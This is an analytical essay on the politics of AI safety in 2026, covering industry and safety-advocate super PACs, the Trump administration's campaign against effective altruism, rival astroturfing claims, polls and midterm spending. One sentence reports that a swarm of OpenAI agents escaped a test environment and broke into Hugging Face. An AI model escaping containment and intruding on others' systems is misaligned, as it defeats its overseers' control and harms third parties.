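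Voters did not clearly favour either party on AI in early 2026. Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026) describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted by Public Opinion Strategies and Hart Research Associates. Asked which party handled AI better, 20% chose Republicans, 19% chose Democrats, and most of the rest said neither or both the same. Views of AI itself already differed by party, with 56% of Democrats negative and 20% positive, compared with 33% negative and 33% positive among Republicans.

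### From Leading the Future to the White House memo

AI industry donors launched Leading the Future in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws and a year before AI safety became front-page news. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

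*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, as the model for groups like Leading the Future. Fairshake raised a huge fund, spent it against candidates who wanted stricter rules, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. A few months after Leading the Future launched, safety advocates responded with a rival network, Public First. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money wouldn't go to elections. That condition may make little difference if the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other costs and spend other donors' money on elections.

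Trump's officials were already hostile to safety arguments. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Roytburg (2025), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was by November 2025 blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruists that he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". That month the Washington Examiner published investigations into an EA-linked nonprofit that had placed fellows in government offices and into a media fellowship funded by technology donors.

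Events in the summer of 2026 gave these critics a much larger audience. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that gained more than 170 million views. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that others followed, including Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. On 12 September Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours.

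Trump responded two days later, telling an audience by telephone that there would be no robot takeover and calling the whole idea "a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By 17 September, the administration's pro-AI meme campaign was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

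The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. A Trump political adviser who didn't work there wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo listed Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband's former role running a philanthropy that funded AI safety under the heading "The Anthropic knot".

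Business leaders also criticised effective altruism. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared the movement to Marxism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. Sankar also wrote that effective altruists wanted to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

Opponents say they are defending themselves. Dossier, a partisan American newsletter, argues that safety advocates "awakened a sleeping giant" by pushing too hard. It says Amodei wants a cartel in which only the largest companies can afford to follow the rules. It is reasonable to worry that regulation will favour large companies. A requirement that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion but 40% from one earning $50 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the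 most powerful models, although a small company building one would still face the cost.

The argument is weaker at explaining why people warn about AI. Zvi points out that AI companies discourage their current employees from discussing existential risk in public, which would be odd if the companies were using fear as marketing. Coxon also accused Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence.

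Advocates probably provoked the surge of attacks in September, but not the opposition itself. Leading the Future already existed, and Sacks had made his main accusation ten months earlier. Amodei had also fallen out badly with the administration earlier in 2026, so some of its hostility had little to do with effective altruism.

### Guilt by association

Attacking effective altruism is easier than attacking AI safety. In December 2025, 80% of American voters wanted a careful approach to AI and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Hardly anyone knew what effective altruism was, so a politician could attack it without telling voters that he opposed something most of them wanted.

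The label also lets critics hold each group responsible for every other group's views. The memo mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without tying any of them to Amodei. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and the average age was about 32, and adds that some members have argued for open borders. An engineer who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour may have no opinion on shrimp welfare or immigration, but can still lose a Republican official's trust because of what someone else in the network wrote.

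Critics can point to real connections when they make these accusations. Open Philanthropy paid for AI policy fellows who worked in federal agencies and congressional offices, and it funded many of the organisations that study AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, has funded several of the same causes. Researchers also move between a few employers, share houses and marry one another.

In a field this small, it is easy to find connections between groups. Suppose one foundation funds 70% of all AI safety groups. If a critic picks five groups at random, there is a 97% chance that at least two share that funder, even if none of the groups has ever spoken to another. A shared funder is therefore very weak evidence that groups coordinate.

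Shared funding can still matter. If the same donors fund three organisations because the staff there already believe AI is dangerous, a legislator who hears the same warning from all three hasn't heard three independent opinions. This is the best argument for looking into funding. Shared funding doesn't make the warning false, but it gives the legislator a reason to check the organisations' evidence or seek another opinion.

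### Two accounts of a hidden campaign

Each side accused the other of astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or centrally organised campaign as spontaneous. Johnston (2026) made the case against the industry in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation, identified dozens of accounts that promoted attacks on AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

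Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, other political groups that oppose regulation, or Andreessen's investment firm. Johnston admits that some had no known ties to the industry, and that a few belonged to people on the left who see fears about AI as industry hype. He also accepts that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny.

His evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest pushed these arguments hard. It doesn't show how much of the criticism came from them, because he chose accounts that were promoting the arguments. To measure that share, he would have to sample all critical posts at random and check who wrote them. We would also expect a sudden rise after major news if people were reacting separately. One of his nine categories, the claim that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, is an ordinary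 policy argument that someone could make without encouragement.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the opposite case, describing a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Its best evidence is the timing. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and Encode's general counsel was among three people who shared the post within 15 minutes, even though Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers.

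Coxon therefore almost certainly planned his announcement with other people's help. But people who resign in protest often give a newspaper an interview in advance, and planning one announcement is much simpler than directing two months of events. Effective altruists didn't arrange for OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, and the *Review* doesn't show that anyone told the heads of three rival companies to endorse Amodei's essay.

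Most of its other evidence consists of personal links, including old accounts on an effective altruism forum, former employers, shared donors and even whom one researcher used to date. It overstates at least one link by naming Tallinn as the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute. He founded the non-profit with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, and Tegmark has long led it.

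The same method works equally well against the *Review*. Peter Thiel co-founded it in 1987, David Sacks once edited it, and Thiel also co-founded Palantir, where Sankar works. None of this shows that they were involved in the article. Johnston has an interest too, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible behaviour by AI companies.

Both accounts are more convincing about who promoted a message than about whether there was a hidden plan. Johnston has better evidence on the overall pattern because he examined thousands of posts, while the *Review* has more specific evidence about one event. Neither found payments or instructions that would prove astroturfing. Nor does either show that voters got their opinions from a campaign, whether they worried about AI or distrusted the people warning about it.

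### Whether the attack changed opinion

The administration's attack didn't make the public stop worrying about AI, but the available polls can't show whether people would have worried more without it.

| Poll | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | December 2025 | 63% extremely or very worried about AI |
| NBC News | March 2026 | 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits |
| Fox News | April 2026 | 54% had an unfavourable view of AI |
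| Blue Rose Research | September 2026 | 64% thought AI likely to threaten humanity's survival |
| Politico | September 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | About 67% expected AI to do society more harm than good |

Each poll in the table asked a different question, so the apparent rise may not reflect a change in opinion. The two NBC polls are the closest match, and the share giving the negative answer was about ten points higher in November than in March. But someone might think AI's risks outweigh its benefits without expecting it to do more harm than good. The samples also differed, since the March poll covered registered voters and the November exit poll covered people who voted.

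Forlini cites the Politico poll to suggest that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, but one poll can't show a change. Coxon's resignation also came less than a week before Trump's remarks, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with good surveys from before and after that month.

The clearest change was in AI's salience to voters. According to David Shor of Blue Rose Research, whose results Zvi quotes, it rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year, but only to about the level of crime. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that 3% of voters named crime as their top concern in CNN's exit poll. AI didn't appear among the top concerns in that poll, but the six listed answers added up to 100%, so voters may not have been able to choose it.

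Trump's supporters would be the most likely to follow his cue. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that 53% of Republicans and 57% of those who identified with his MAGA movement viewed AI favourably. NBC's two-thirds figure for November covers all voters, but it limits how much more favourable Republicans can have become. If Republican candidates won 45% of the vote, about 26% of their voters must have expected AI to do more harm than good for the total to reach two-thirds, even if all other voters expected the same. If 80% of other voters did, the Republican share would be about half.

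A substantial number of Republican voters clearly remained concerned about AI, though the share might have been higher without Trump. Republican politicians didn't all follow him either. Zvi's account of a Senate hearing in September describes senators from both parties who wanted new laws and stricter liability for AI developers. But Zvi is sympathetic to AI safety, and senators who attend a hearing on dangerous AI are probably more concerned than their colleagues.

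The attack may have done more harm to effective altruism than to AI safety. Few Americans knew of the movement, so millions may have first heard of it from an official who called it dangerous. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the administration raised awareness of the movement while lowering inclination towards it. FTX's collapse had little effect on the wider public, but the White House made effective altruism the main villain, which most news stories about FTX's collapse had not done.

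### Money and results in the midterms

Both sides had some success in the November congressional elections. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news service, carried a syndicated report with the totals.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stronger safeguards | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
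| Spending on Alex Bores | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate (at least 85%, against 59%), but it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. Sledge found that just before the election, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending on campaigns had gone to contested general-election races.

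Spending totals also depend on what people count. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. But the two networks' reported totals add up to at least $117 million. State races explain a little of the difference, because Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor.

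The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. He lost, although more was spent supporting him than opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could turn Bores down without opposing his policy. Other politicians could still take his loss as a warning against regulating AI.

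Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. In this case the industry's own campaign provoked a backlash. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thinks companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

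In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state. Graham's loss is weak evidence that voters punished her for accepting the industry's help, because Republicans did badly across the country. Most Republicans in the closest races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them, according to a count by *Fortune* that Stan cites. If AI policy had been decisive, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better.

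Voters had larger reasons to reject Republicans. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters for the Associated Press. About 40% wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and fewer than 20% wanted it to express support for him. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

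Data centres were also a different issue from AI safety, and opposition to a local one is weak evidence of what someone thinks Congress should do about superintelligence. Most people who opposed having a data centre nearby voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans opposed them too and still voted mainly for their own party. A person can share an advocate's position without letting it decide their vote.

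Winning candidates may not vote as their donors hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of Leading the Future's money, called for federal rules to make AI development careful and transparent. Donalds backed state AI laws that the group's funders opposed. On the other side, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws. Their experience drafting such laws may help the cause more than an extra vote would.

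Donors can also influence legislators who never face a hostile advertisement. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry therefore needs far fewer senators to block a bill than advocates need to pass one.

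The elections may increase partisan division even though AI didn't decide them. Two Democrats, Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, made data centres a central issue in their campaigns. Another Democrat, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech. Republicans grew more sceptical about climate change after Democrats warned about it more, so Democrats who take up AI safety could make Republican support harder to win, even if they mean to help.

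### Ways to respond

Among other responses to organised opposition, advocates have suggested publishing who funds each group and on what conditions. Disclosure can make a critic's research easier, and it wouldn't have stopped the *Stanford Review*, which used Encode's own list of supporters to connect the group with effective altruism. But it weakens the claim that a group has something to hide, and disclosing a donor is much less damaging than having a reporter discover one. Groups could also explain whether donors can influence their research, which the amount of money alone doesn't show.

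Another approach is to find conservatives who are willing to make the case. Merkley and Stecula's results support this, since the same warning may put Republicans off when it comes from a Democrat. Republican legislators have already taken up the issue. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, helped lead the September hearing, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Such politicians will persuade more people if they have their own reasons for concern. If a safety group pays someone to look like an independent conservative, critics will eventually find out and can accurately call it astroturfing.

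Advocates can't easily control the cues from Democrats. A candidate who wins votes by attacking AI companies has no reason to stop just because researchers worry about polarisation. But advocates can make sure bills have sponsors from both parties and avoid campaigning for just one party. Public First has separate arms for Republicans and Democrats, but because Democrats did much better in November, its money may still have helped make AI safety look like a Democratic cause.

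Some people want effective altruism and AI safety to use separate names. A researcher at an AI safety organisation who has never joined the movement has good reason to say so, and groups that work on AI can describe themselves by what they do. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism also objects to equating the two. But new names won't help if the people and donors stay the same. Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement for years. Daniela Amodei has said, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother denies being a member. The memo's author named them both anyway, and her marriage to Holden Karnofsky made the denial easy to mock.

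A group that denies its ties to effective altruists can also be accused of hiding them. If it has taken their money, it can avoid this accusation by saying so, and then explain where it disagrees with them or why the funding doesn't affect its findings. Critics may still dislike the connection.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has chosen to explain itself more openly. Robinson told AFP that the movement could "do a better job explaining" how it approaches hard questions and trade-offs. The movement has no leader, which makes this harder. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good to have no single spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told."

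The research on corrections gives some support to Robinson's choice, since it suggests the Centre can rebut the charge about shrimp without spreading it. But a rebuttal won't satisfy someone who understands the movement and thinks spending any charitable money on shrimp is absurd.

Openness is also riskier for AI safety than for effective altruism. Robinson wants curious people to learn about the whole movement, but a group trying to win Republican votes for an AI law gains nothing from a public argument about animal suffering. The Centre can defend its full range of causes while AI safety groups talk about AI, as long as neither hides its links with the other.
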